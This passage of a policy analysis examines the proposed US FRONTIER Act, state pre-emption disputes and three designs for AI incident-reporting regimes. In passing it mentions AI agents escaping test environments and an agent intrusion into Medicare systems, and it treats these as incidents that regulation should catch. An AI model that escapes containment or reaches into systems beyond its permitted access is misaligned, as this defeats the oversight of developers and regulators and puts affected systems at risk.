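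A floor would close both gaps in principle, but someone must decide which law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises this question. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only after an injury. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal 72 hours, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. Comparing each duty separately would be clearer than ranking whole laws, and a shared form would let a company meet both deadlines with one report.

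CCIA, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws generally, including 131 enacted in 2025, so it is weak evidence of the cost of a few frontier laws that share most of their definitions. Build American AI, an industry-backed group, similarly warns in Semafor's *Debatable* that start-ups could not cope with 50 sets of rules, though the three state laws that the bill targets place most of their burdens on much larger companies.

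Developers' positions are harder to establish. Trahan's office quoted no AI developer among the bill's supporters. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In its draft bill, Anthropic accepts testing and outside evaluation but would leave the decision to halt a model to a judge.

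State lawmakers in both parties have resisted pre-emption. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to overturn state protections. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, also favours a federal floor. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can displace state AI laws without Congress.

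Civil-society groups mostly prefer the FRONTIER Act to the June draft, but they have reservations. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objects to pre-emption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal, which is a serious omission.

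The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action between its referral to two committees on July 23 and early September. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but by late November Trahan had still not released the revised text. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will have a House majority of at least 259 to 173 in the next Congress, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. A version without Republican support would be hard to pass in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it.

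### Report first and legislate later

Under the most cautious design, a government collects incident reports for a fixed period and then decides which direct rules it needs. The regulator must be able to compare incidents, demand missing records and publish what it learns. It doesn't need to set safety standards at the start, so this design suits a small office with little experience.

The voluntary White House accord could supply some of that experience. On December 3, its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. If the auditors share their methods with officials, Commerce would know more about which checks work before it licenses anyone. But companies don't have to publish the results. A vice chair of the White House task force has suggested that auditors report to company boards, which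 would have reason to keep embarrassing findings private.

The danger is that the later step never happens, or happens years late, as with CIRCIA. The June draft's three-year expiry was a useful safeguard because both sides would have had reason to return to Congress, industry to renew the limits on state law and safety groups to renew the audits. A similar clause could require the regulator to publish its evidence six months before the expiry date.

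This design also limits overreach, because the government restricts models only after it has evidence. The design fails if the first serious incident is irreversible, as a theft of model weights would be.

### Reports that trigger stronger powers

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the second design, in which companies face light duties until an incident shows that a model or developer needs closer control. The regulator needs staff available at any hour who can judge a technical report within days and obtain the underlying records. The bill gives the Under Secretary access to assessors' supporting materials but no general power to subpoena a developer, so officials would know less about companies below the top tier.

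Time limits and hearings restrain overreach, but preventing delay requires a separate rule. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral within seven days, either by issuing an order or by explaining in writing why none is necessary. It could also create intermediate powers that don't require officials to show that 50 people might die. For example, if an agent escaped from a test, officials could require the developer to repair its test environment before resuming.

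The weakness of this design is that it makes reporting riskier for the company. In the earlier example, a report cost $5 million and an unreported incident had a 20% chance of exposure. Under the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day, concealing the incident for 30 days would cost an expected $6 million, so reporting would be slightly cheaper. Now suppose a report also brings a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost the company $200 million. The expected cost of reporting rises to $25 million, and the added penalty for silence would have to exceed $125 million. Exposure could also lead to a suspension, and the same 10% chance would contribute $20 million of that penalty, but the fines would take 105 days to make up the rest.

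A law could reduce this disincentive by guaranteeing companies time to fix a problem if they report it promptly and denying them that time if they hide it. The bill's opportunity to cure is a start, but it does not depend on how promptly the company reported. Liability relief for companies that report would not remove the disincentive by itself, because they would still face the threat of suspension.

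### Permanent rules with reporting as a check

Aviation and nuclear power use the third design, in which standards apply from the beginning and reports show where those standards fail. In November 2026, Australia's government decided to adopt a package of this kind, with compulsory incident reports, independent checks on models and a regulator. It has only announced the policy, and developers will have no new duties until it becomes law.

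The Medicare intrusion would be a good test of the eventual rules. A reporting duty without required monitoring would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Checks on models before their release in Australia would have missed an agent that OpenAI was using internally. Australian inspectors might also have trouble examining servers abroad, although the government could make access to evidence a condition of selling a model in Australia.

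This design requires the most work from a regulator, which must write standards, inspect companies and revise the standards as technology changes. The regulator would do best to start with what inspectors can already test, such as access to model weights and the isolation of test environments. Incident reports would then help it find its mistakes. If agents escaped from companies that had passed inspection, the standard would probably be too weak, whereas escapes from companies that had failed would point to poor enforcement.

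Published standards and fixed deadlines for decisions would limit delay and arbitrary demands. Regular reviews would let the regulator drop requirements that no longer help. Tests of model behaviour would still be missing, so permanent rules on behaviour would remain unreliable.

Regulators may also play down reports that cast doubt on their own approvals. The United States reduces this conflict of interest in aviation by keeping accident investigators separate from the FAA. The FRONTIER Act would have the same Under Secretary license assessors and review the incidents those assessors failed to prevent.
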